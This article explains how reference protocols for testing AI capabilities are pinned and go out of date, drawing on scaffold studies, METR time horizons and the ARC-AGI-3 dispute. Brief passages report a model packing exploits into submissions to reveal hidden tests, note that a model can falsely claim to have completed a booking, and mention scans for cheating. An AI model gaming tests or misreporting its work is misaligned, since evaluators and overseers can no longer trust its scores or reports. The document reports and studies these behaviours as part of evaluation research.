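# How reference protocols for testing AI capabilities are versioned and updated

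## What is a reference evaluation protocol, and why is it fixed?

A reference evaluation protocol is an agreed, written procedure for testing an AI model, in which everything that affects the score stays the same from one test to the next. Benchmark maintainers use such protocols to rank models. Governments or companies that base obligations on a model's capabilities also need one, because a rule that takes effect at a certain score is unclear until the parties agree on how to measure that score. The drawback is that the written procedure stays the same while people keep finding better ways to get work out of a model.

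### Testing a model as an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To test whether it can do longer tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program, evaluators run it as an agent by connecting it to software that passes it the task, then repeatedly carries out the actions it requests and returns the results until the attempt ends. This software is called the scaffold, or in many sources the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes what the scaffold does at each turn. It assembles a prompt from the task, the standing instructions, a catalogue of tools and the record so far. It then classifies the model's reply as a final answer, a request to use a tool or a malformed string, runs any requested tool, handles any error, and shortens the record when it grows too long. It stops after some number of steps.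 The people who build the scaffold choose how it does each of these things.

The tools typically include a command line and a text editor, and sometimes a web browser. A token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or part of a word). The task set supplies the problems, and a test program, a person or another language model scores each attempt as the grader. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes what the model writes from the final state of its environment, since a model can write that it has booked a flight when no booking exists.

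Models answer with some randomness, so evaluators run each task several times. Scores can vary widely between runs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.733 (11 of 15) on a set of customer-service tasks and 0.867 (13 of 15) when the same configuration ran a second time.

A model's score can vary with elicitation as well as randomness. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's abilities through prompts, tools, scaffolds, more computing power or further training. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models under three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and file reading. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a full plan before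 using any tool. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher on the harder questions with the best scaffold than with the worst. That gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software defect; counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a somewhat different set of tools, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the data did not support this.

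Zhang and colleagues cite leaderboard results in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standardized scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, its developer's coding product. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9 points separating the six leading models under the standardized scaffold. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better elicitation.

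### What the protocol has to pin

To pin a part of the test is to fix it at a stated version. A protocol that pins the scaffold and leaves the rest open will still produce scores that drift. It has to cover at least the following:

- The model, by dated snapshot, because a provider can point a product name at a newer version. Starace could do this for most models, but Google's preview model offered nothing more exact than its preview label.
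- The scaffold's code, with its prompts, its settings for randomness, and its rules for retrying and stopping.
- The tools and, where tasks need the web, the pages. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, built an offline mode that swaps live access for stored snapshots, since a vanished page can look like a failure of the model.
- The budget of tokens, time and steps.
- The computer on which the agent works. Anthropic found that a strict memory limit can kill a test container during a momentary spike, and so end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.
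- The tasks and the number of attempts at each. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives the case of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI tested on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with its infrastructure.
- The grader, including any second model that judges answers or plays the part of a customer.
- The treatment of cheating. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model packed exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR reported that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

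The settings of the developer's interface are easier to overlook. Evaluators usually access a model through an API, a service that accepts requests and returns replies, and the same model can behave differently depending on the API and its settings. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that scores on one benchmark differed by 23 points between its own interface and a common standard one. In another case, a hosting service never received the setting for how much reasoning the model should do, so the three effort levels gave the same performance.

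Two further settings concern memory. Many current models write private reasoning before they act, and the scaffold may keep that reasoning for the next call or discard it. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the scaffold may delete the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which developers call compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction. A protocol that specified the model, tasks and tools but not these settings would have allowed both results.

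### The time horizon and an imaginary agreement

A threshold is the score at which a duty or restriction begins to apply. Benchmark percentages make poor thresholds because 60% on easy tasks means something different from 60% on hard ones. METR's time horizon rates models on a scale that a lawmaker could understand. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model itself runs.

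Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, set out the method. METR had skilled professionals do most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task; researchers estimated the rest. It then ran each agent about eight times on each of some 170 tasks, from one-second choices to jobs of many hours, and counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task had a continuous score, a threshold set at human performance decided which it was. Finally the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to each model's results:

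p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the model's 50% time horizon, and β the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve estimates h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. For a model with an 8-hour horizon and, for simplicity, β = 1 with natural logarithms, the chance of success is eight ninths on a 1-hour task, two thirds on a 4-hour task and one third on a 16-hour task. Its 80% time horizon would be 2 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as their 50% horizons.

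The curve is smoother than the results it summarizes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the 90-minute to 3-hour tasks, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the others.

Suppose several states agree to restrict a model if, and only if, its 50% time horizon under the reference protocol is 8 hours or more. The threshold is arbitrary, but it is within the range that METR's tasks could measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the suite it used until its November 2026 update, which added much longer tasks.

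The parties could not simply adopt METR's practice as their protocol, because METR does not fix the scaffold. In the 2025 study, most models ran under the same basic scaffold, but METR used a slightly different one for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview, which seemed to struggle with tools. In METR's later procedure, with six runs per task, evaluators first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a suitable scaffold and make adjustments. This is sensible for a research group because it reduces spurious failures. Under the 8-hour agreement, however, the tester's choice of scaffold could put a model over the threshold, so the agreement has to specify which scaffold to use.

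### Why the parties want a fixed procedure

A developer whose model scores close to 8 hours will want to know that its competitors faced the same test. *Claw-Eval* (2026) uses the same scaffold for every model, with no prompt, wrapper or retry rule for any particular one, and anyone can check this in the published code. But identical code can still suit some models better than others. In Starace's experiment, the choice of scaffold moved GPT-5.5's score by about 6 points on the harder questions, compared with 28 for Claude Opus 4.7. On a set of retail customer-service tasks, GPT-4o led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% in the benchmark's original scores, but trailed it by 28.7% to 55.7% under the shared scaffold used by Zhu and colleagues. Both models are old, so current ones may not show a swing that large.

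How much the choice of scaffold matters seems to depend on the tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports agreement between scaffolds on how models rank of 0.852 for one benchmark and 0.151 for another, though the uncertainty around the low figure is wide. Pinning a scaffold gives every developer the same procedure, but they can still reasonably disagree about which one to pin.

Repeatability is the more certain benefit of a fixed protocol. *Claw-Eval* avoids commercial products such as Claude Code as scaffolds because they change between releases, and nobody can then reproduce the old score. A fixed procedure and a saved record of each attempt also give the parties a way to settle disputes. Suppose one state reports 7 hours for a model and another reports 9. If each used its own scaffold, both may be right, and they have no way to resolve the difference. If both followed the protocol,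 they can compare the records, look for a departure from the procedure and run the test again. Some disagreement will still remain because the estimate for any single model has wide error bars, so the agreement would have to state whether the central estimate or one end of the range counts.

### Comparable scores and current abilities

Under the agreement, scores must be comparable with earlier ones and must also show what people can currently make a model do. A good protocol can meet both requirements at signing, but not later if it stays frozen. In an invented example, a model scores 6 hours at signing, and two years later users with a newer scaffold get the same unaltered model to 9 hours. The frozen protocol still gives 6, so the restrictions do not apply. If the parties switch to the newer scaffold, the model scores 9 and falls under the restrictions, although only the test has changed.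 Every older score is then on a different scale from the new ones.

Evaluators already face this conflict. Starace notes that METR treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds, since better elicitation could raise them. Epoch AI recommends comparing models with a standardized scaffold but using leading commercial products to assess what the best models can do, and acknowledges that each choice has drawbacks. ARC Prize, which maintains ARC-AGI-3, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it now publishes results under both a shared scaffold and one that uses each provider's own memory features. Zhang and colleagues accept a single locked scaffold as a valid basis for comparison but warn that the resulting ranking holds only under that scaffold. Their alternative is to test every model under several scaffolds, which makes the result depend less on one design but does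 not remove the conflict, because a fixed set of scaffolds also becomes outdated.

### Agreements in force

No international agreement in force appears to fix a reference evaluation protocol. The closest text is the Paris Declaration, which nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. In the version on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", and agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standardized format. The text specifies no scaffold, task set, threshold or procedure for revising the methods. The governments of the United States and China, Google and Meta had not signed, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*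 adds that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

The United States and China are at an earlier stage. Before a summit in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out how to share methods of testing advanced AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A network of public AI institutes from ten jurisdictions, including the United States, completed its first document on best practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), but it is non-binding guidance. Evidence on how reference protocols go out of date and how their maintainers revise them therefore has to come from benchmarks, evaluation institutes and regulatory codes of practice, none of which had to hold rival states to a shared threshold.

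## How does a pinned scaffold become obsolete?

A pinned scaffold becomes obsolete because its code stays fixed while the things around it change. Researchers find better ways to run models, developers train new models to rely on features the scaffold lacks, longer attempts run into its limits, and companies retire the interfaces it uses. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark offers some evidence on each of these changes. About four months after its release in March 2026, OpenAI publicly challenged its official scaffold, and both sides have published figures.

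Each game in ARC-AGI-3 shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and offers a handful of actions, with no instructions and no stated goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration, keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and reserves another 55 for its competition. The semi-private games carry some risk of leaking, because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' computers during a test.

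A model earns credit for finishing a level in few actions compared with people. If h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model takes, the score for the level is (h/a)², up to a cap. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels also count for more than early ones. A scaffold that makes a model lose what it has learned and explore again can therefore reduce the model's score by more than half, even on levels it completes.

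### New techniques

At release, ARC Prize tested models with a scaffold that did little more than connect them to the game. The model received the grid and replied with an action, but could not run code. Outside teams have built much more elaborate scaffolds. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone prize, for the best open-source entry by 30 June 2026, with a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python. The team's scaffold turns the game state into variables. The model then reasons, calls helper functions, runs code, takes an action and looks at the result before starting again. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. That score comes from the competition's own games and reflects the model as well as the scaffold.

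ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside scaffold with a sandbox for running code. ARC Prize found that in a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program for navigation, then one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game. A model can't write and run such programs in a scaffold that accepts only game actions.

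An old scaffold can become useful again when companies build a newer technique into their models. ARC Prize expects this to happen with the best general ideas from outside scaffolds. Its example is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. By ARC Prize's account, researchers first wrapped this technique around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. Such a model uses the technique even under an old scaffold. Older models tested under the same scaffold do not get the benefit, so their scores stay too low.

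### Models trained for features that the scaffold lacks

OpenAI trains its models to write private reasoning before each reply or tool call. During training, that reasoning stays in the conversation, and long histories are compacted into summaries. ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product, work the same way. If a scaffold discards the reasoning between steps, the model works under conditions that differ from its training. The same scaffold doesn't cause this problem for a model that never reasons privately, so the problem can appear suddenly with a new generation of models.

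OpenAI wrote that ARC-AGI-3 was not the first public benchmark on which it had been surprised by low scores and then found that a generic scaffold was dropping the reasoning. Companies also change their own scaffolds when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced an update to the Codex scaffold alongside the new model. A protocol that pinned the previous version of Codex would have been one version behind on release day.

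### Limits that begin to bind

The official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold kept at most 175,000 characters of history and dropped the oldest messages beyond that. At one character per cell, a full grid takes 4,096 characters, so the scaffold could hold at most 42 grids. One late level in a public game takes about 50 actions even with no wasted moves, so the scaffold would drop the first grids before the player finished the level.

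Losing the record of its first moves does more harm to a model that has used them to work out the rules, because it may have to discover those rules again. A limit that was harmless when the parties chose it can therefore become harmful once models learn more from their first moves.

A budget can have the same effect. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level, because running a frontier model on the full set costs tens of thousands of dollars. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a model that takes five times the baseline earns only 4% of the credit for that level. The effect could be larger if ARC Prize stops a model on an early level, because models must play the levels in order and the later ones are worth more.

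The cap on spending was less realistic. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* limits a single semi-private run to $10,000, and according to a note on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the leaderboard shows only systems below that cost. Yet every run of GPT-6 Astra that ARC Prize published in September 2026 cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize could exceed its own cap to get a result, but a tester bound by an agreement would have had to stop or get the other parties' consent first.

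A pinned time-out can also cut a model off before it finishes. ARC Prize sometimes cannot complete a test at a given level of reasoning effort because requests to the model time out and retries fail, which happens more often at higher levels. A pinned time-out is thus most likely to interrupt a model at the settings that produce the longest reasoning.

### Interfaces that companies retire

The scaffold connects to a commercial model through an API, and the model's developer decides how long to keep that API running. OpenAI now calls its Chat Completions interface "legacy" and advises developers to use its Responses API, which can keep the model's reasoning from one call to the next. OpenAI's post sets no date for closing Chat Completions. If OpenAI did close it, a scaffold written for it could not test any OpenAI model until someone rewrote the connection, and the parties would have to revise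 the protocol just to keep using it.

The scaffold can fall behind well before that, when a company adds new features only to the newer interface. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute was partly over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked features available for Anthropic's Claude. If so, the same scaffold code tested the two companies' models under different conditions.

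Part of a system can also change after its interface is pinned. ARC Prize gives models no tools in its official tests, but acknowledges that a model may use its own tools behind the API, where ARC Prize cannot see them. The model's provider can change those tools while the API address, request format and scaffold stay the same.

### Constant gaps and growing gaps

Some elicitation gaps are easy to correct. If an old scaffold halved every model's time horizon, the parties to the imaginary 8-hour agreement could set the threshold at 4 hours under that scaffold and restrict exactly the models they meant to. The ranking of models would also stay the same.

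No single correction works if the loss grows from one generation to the next. Suppose the pinned scaffold brings out 80% of an older model's horizon but only 50% of a newer one's. With the best available scaffold, the older model reaches 10 hours and the newer one 15. With the pinned scaffold, they reach 8 hours and 7.5 hours, so the agreement restricts the weaker model but not the stronger one. Lowering the threshold to 7.5 hours would restrict both, but it would also restrict an older-generation model with a best horizon of about 9 hours and 25 minutes, which the original threshold exempted. The next generation would then require another correction.

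The cause of the gap suggests which kind to expect. A technique that helps all models equally would produce a constant gap, though Starace's results on GAIA suggest that such techniques are uncommon. Memory limits are more likely to produce a growing gap because newer models have more useful work to lose. Missing features are also more likely to do so, because newer models have had more training in using them. A scaffold that depends on a closed interface produces no score.

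### The original ARC-AGI-3 rule

ARC Prize announced at release that it would use no harness for official scores. It still needed software to send the grid, keep a history and carry out the moves, which is a scaffold in the sense used here. In the same short prompt, it told every model that it was playing a game, that the goal was to win, and that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn.

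ARC Prize made the rule because it wanted to measure a model's general intelligence, and testing the model with a scaffold full of advice about the games would partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the scaffold. To gauge the problem, it hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three public games, then tested them on the full public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without an added scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the scaffold.

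ARC Prize concluded from this that the model could read the grids and use the interface, since it nearly solved one of the games that way, but that a scaffold built for some games did not reliably help with others. The second conclusion is a good reason to exclude scaffolds designed around a benchmark. It has less bearing on features such as retained reasoning, which contain no information about the games and which any API user can turn on.

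ARC Prize put other scaffolds on a separate community leaderboard. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, submitters report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores there, from public games. The best model on the official leaderboard at release was Opus 4.6, with 0.50%.

### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private games. OpenAI found this odd for a model that had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. Its researchers reviewed some of the attempts and saw the model spend a long time on each move without making much progress. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and the short notes beside them, but not the plans behind them. It also lost the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

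OpenAI then rebuilt the test with its Responses API, keeping the model's reasoning and using compaction instead of deleting old messages. These changes raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote about one-sixth as many output tokens, since it no longer had to interpret the game again before every action. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

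The experiment is limited because OpenAI wrote the new scaffold itself and ran it only on public games. It did not report separate scores for keeping the reasoning and for compaction, so the figures do not show how much each contributed. Its scaffold also measured the history limit in tokens instead of characters, but the two limits are similar because OpenAI's software turns each grid cell into about one token.

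OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because it sells the model and the API it recommended. It published the post on 29 July, five days after a competitor, Anthropic, had taken the record. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.16% for Anthropic's model, which was tested at only one level of reasoning effort because time was short. The Decoder presented OpenAI's 38.3% as beating this score, but OpenAI's figure comes from the public games and Anthropic's from the semi-private ones.

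Nobody can confidently correct for that difference, because ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. It described the public games as materially easier in the April version of *ARC-AGI-3*, but in its testing policy it describes them as harder and predicts higher scores on the semi-private set. Under the official scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private set, which fits the April description, but one model's results are not enough to settle the question.

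### GPT-6 Astra under two scaffolds

In September 2026 ARC Prize ran its own comparison, using a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, and the semi-private games. The "Standard harness" carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter harness" keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction for long conversations. The table below gives the scores and costs ARC Prize published for six levels of reasoning effort; the last column is the difference between the two harnesses' scores.

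| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

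The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results under each scaffold, but they come from different effort levels. At maximum effort under both scaffolds, the gap is 35.9 points. ARC Prize uses a single run, so differences of a point or two between adapter scores probably mean little. The Standard score at low effort, which is half the score with no reasoning effort, may also be partly due to chance.

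The gap between the scaffolds is too large and too consistent to explain that way. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. That result also hints at the cause. If the model really writes no private reasoning at the lowest setting, keeping the reasoning cannot explain the gain there, and most of it must come from compaction or some other difference in how the adapter handles the history.

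A Standard run also cost between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much as an adapter run at the same effort. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both scaffolds solved, across public and semi-private games, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster. An outdated scaffold can therefore exhaust a fixed budget sooner, which would lower the score further.

ARC Prize's figures largely remove the doubt about OpenAI's interest in the result, because they come from the benchmark's maintainer and from games that OpenAI could not prepare for in the same way as the public ones. ARC Prize used a different model and different games, so it did not replicate OpenAI's test, but its figures show that the same kind of change can have an even larger effect.

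### Did the gap grow?

The two settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and the adapter added about 36 to GPT-6 Astra's at maximum effort. These figures are weak evidence of a growing gap, because the first comes from public games run with OpenAI's software and the second from semi-private games run with ARC Prize's. Results that ARC Prize released in December 2026 seem to show the gap shrinking. According to Faisal, who does not name the set of games, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter, a gap of about 30 points.

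The benchmark's ceiling makes that decline hard to interpret. Once a model scores 100% with the better scaffold, any improvement with the older one narrows the gap, even if the model's abilities keep growing in ways the games can't measure. A time horizon has no upper limit, so a protocol that uses one could show a growing gap for longer if its tasks remained hard enough.

The December results give clearer evidence that the scaffold does not affect all companies' models equally. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% under the Standard harness and 97.5% with its adapter. The adapters narrowed its gap behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 20.5 points to 2.5, so a correction that suited OpenAI's model would have been too small for Google's. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%, but Faisal gives no adapter score for it.

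New models also play much better under the Standard harness. In a like-for-like comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Some of this gain may reflect better note-taking, which ARC Prize hoped to see. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to ARC's colors, though the prompt contained no key and did not mention the benchmark. Such training would raise a model's score more than its general ability, and could hide part of the loss that an outdated scaffold causes.

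### What ARC Prize and OpenAI each defend

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives models everything they need to solve the games and leaves them to decide what to write down. ARC Prize told them in the prompt at release that their replies would carry over, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have written its plans in those replies. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should succeed under these conditions. On that view, a model that takes poor notes has failed part of the test. The shared interface also lets ARC Prize compare companies without giving any of them special treatment.

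OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings that best match real use in its products. Few customers would choose to run a model in a way that costs more and works worse. OpenAI's models learned to keep their reasoning in private messages, so requiring them to repeat it in visible notes tests a habit that OpenAI had no reason to teach them.

These positions address different questions, and the Standard harness is still useful for ARC Prize's. GPT-6 Astra's scores differed by as much as 45 points between effort levels on the Standard harness, while with the adapter all six levels scored within about 3 points of each other, near the top of the scale. A harder condition can therefore be more informative for ranking models. But the shared interface suits some companies' models better than others.

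OpenAI's argument is stronger for an agreement that restricts models above a threshold, because the risk depends on what people can do with a model, and any API customer could use these settings. A score of 62.7% would have been a serious underestimate of what GPT-6 Astra could already do in those games on the day ARC Prize published it.

### Reporting two labeled scores

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's case in July. According to The Decoder, he ruled out scaffolds that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He considered general API settings fair if they were available to all users and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

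With the GPT-6 Astra results, ARC Prize decided to publish both scores on its leaderboard and label the scaffold behind each. It has since added the two conditions to its testing policy, which an outside academic panel reviews. Reporting the two scores separately keeps the Standard scores comparable with one another and shows readers how much they may leave out.

Even with labels, the second condition does not compare models alone, because each company designs its own features for managing the history. An adapter score for Gemini 4 Argon and one for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore measure two combinations of model and software. A single company's adapter is also hard to pin, because ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves, and OpenAI can change how its compaction works behind the API. The research firm SemiAnalysis went further in using companies' own software with GDPx,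 a test of long professional tasks announced in November 2026. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that SemiAnalysis ran models in their makers' own products where it could, with Claude in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Such results are close to what customers get, but they compare whole products.

Labels also get lost when other people repeat the scores. TNW found that many reports had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% under the Standard harness, and admitted that its own coverage had done the same. The comparison credited the model with the scaffold's improvement as well as its own.

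An agreement has to specify which score counts, whereas a benchmark can let its readers choose between two. If a restriction applied at 80% on the semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra would have been well below the threshold under the Standard harness and well above it with the adapter. OpenAI wanted a high score on a public leaderboard, so it had good reason to look for faults in the scaffold and publish what it found. A restriction would also change that incentive, because OpenAI would benefit from a low score and could keep quiet about the same faults.

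## How can one tell that the reference scaffold has fallen behind?

Developers may not disclose a scaffold's faults, so the parties have to check it themselves. The basic check is to run the same models on the same tasks with both the reference scaffold and another that represents current practice. If the models do clearly better with the other scaffold, the reference scaffold has fallen behind on that kind of task.

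Comparing the reference scaffold with a rival can only reveal what the rival does better. If both discard a model's reasoning, their scores may be similar and both too low. Obvious rivals include commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex, because many people use them, and winning entries in open competitions. On ARC-AGI-3, the gap was so large that a single comparison was enough to show that the reference scaffold had fallen behind. Smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from chance, and a fault in the set-up can create or hide them.

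### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR measures most time horizons with two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes the next action. In Triframe, an advisor first proposes a strategy, several actors suggest actions in parallel, and several raters compare the suggestions. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action.

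Codex is also a simple loop, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code can start extra agents to search through code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including instructions to keep a to-do list, and each company has tuned its product for its own models. METR acknowledges that people expect these differences to make the products perform much better, and so doubt its results.

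In January METR (2026) enlarged its task suite and moved to new testing software. It already had horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and for GPT-5 with Triframe. In February one of its researchers ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex and compared the results using a bootstrap. A bootstrap draws many new task sets at random from the original, allowing repeats, so a set may include one task twice and omit another. Recalculating both horizons for each set shows how much the comparison depends on which tasks are in the suite. By the usual standard, a scaffold must have the longer horizon in about 97.5% of these sets before testers call it better.

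Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but not strongly enough to meet the standard. METR concluded that the choice of scaffold made no large difference for these two models, and that the same is probably true of other recent models.

METR tried to give the products a fair chance. It added messages showing the model how much of its token budget remained, and retries for requests that timed out. It then looked for tasks on which the products had done much worse than its own scaffolds and read the records of those attempts. In some cases the scoring code had rejected a correct answer because it contained a space or a line break, and METR regraded those attempts as successes. It also used a language model to scan all the attempts for cheating, and reviewed the flagged ones by hand.

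The token budget could also have made the comparison unfair. METR allowed Opus 4.5 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. To check whether that was enough, it plotted the horizon each combination of model and scaffold would have reached if every attempt still unfinished at a given number of tokens counted as a failure. A curve that levels off suggests that more tokens would not help. The curve for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had not clearly leveled off, so METR ran that combination again with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

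The records suggest some reasons why the products did not win. With Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them in a script that never printed the results. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively and often check the agent's work, whereas no one responds to the agent during METR's tests.

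METR acknowledged that it tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using the Codex scaffold. The researcher doubted that this would more than double the horizon, but a doubling would change the outcome under the 8-hour agreement for any model that scored between 4 and 8 hours. METR also described its connections to both products as rough, and thought that more prompting against giving up early could moderately improve performance.

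METR's preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR compared each product with the stronger of its two scaffolds for that model. This limits the result more for an agreement than for METR, because a protocol that pinned only ReAct would have tested GPT-5 with the weaker scaffold. The result does not show that ReAct alone would have done as well as Codex.

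An earlier METR check supports the same conclusion. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's main scaffold and less than an hour with Codex, though it could not run both on exactly the same tasks. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than the main one, but METR had spent much less time refining it. Compaction was one of the changes that raised scores so much on ARC-AGI-3, so a feature that matters greatly on one benchmark may make little difference on another. The parties should therefore run the check on the protocol's own kind of task.

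In April 2026, some critics argued that much of the progress programmers had noticed during 2025 came from better scaffolds, and that METR's chart had understated the best available performance since Claude Code and Codex came out. They had overlooked METR's tests and later added a correction. They also complained that METR's suite had too few long tasks to separate the strongest models. A METR researcher agreed that this was a real problem and said METR was working on longer tasks, but that they were hard to make.

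### Three scaffolds on GAIA

METR compared one pair of scaffolds for each model. Starace's GAIA experiment gives a fuller picture because it ran all five models under all three scaffolds. Starace also preregistered it, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data, so that nobody could choose the most striking comparison afterwards. Each model was to attempt 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times under each scaffold, for a total of 6,255 attempts, of which 5,907 finished without a software error. GAIA's official scoring program graded the answers, with no language model as judge.

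The table gives the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold. It excludes attempts spoiled by a defect in the connection to Anthropic's models. "Multi-agent" is the scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater, and "plan-first" is the one that begins with a full plan.

| Model | Gap, easier questions (points) | Gap, harder questions (points) | Best scaffold, harder questions | Worst scaffold, harder questions |
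|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 26.2 | Multi-agent | Plan-first |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 22.1 | Multi-agent | ReAct |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | 27.9 | Multi-agent | ReAct |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.7 | 16.7 | Plan-first | ReAct |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 5.8 | Plan-first | ReAct |

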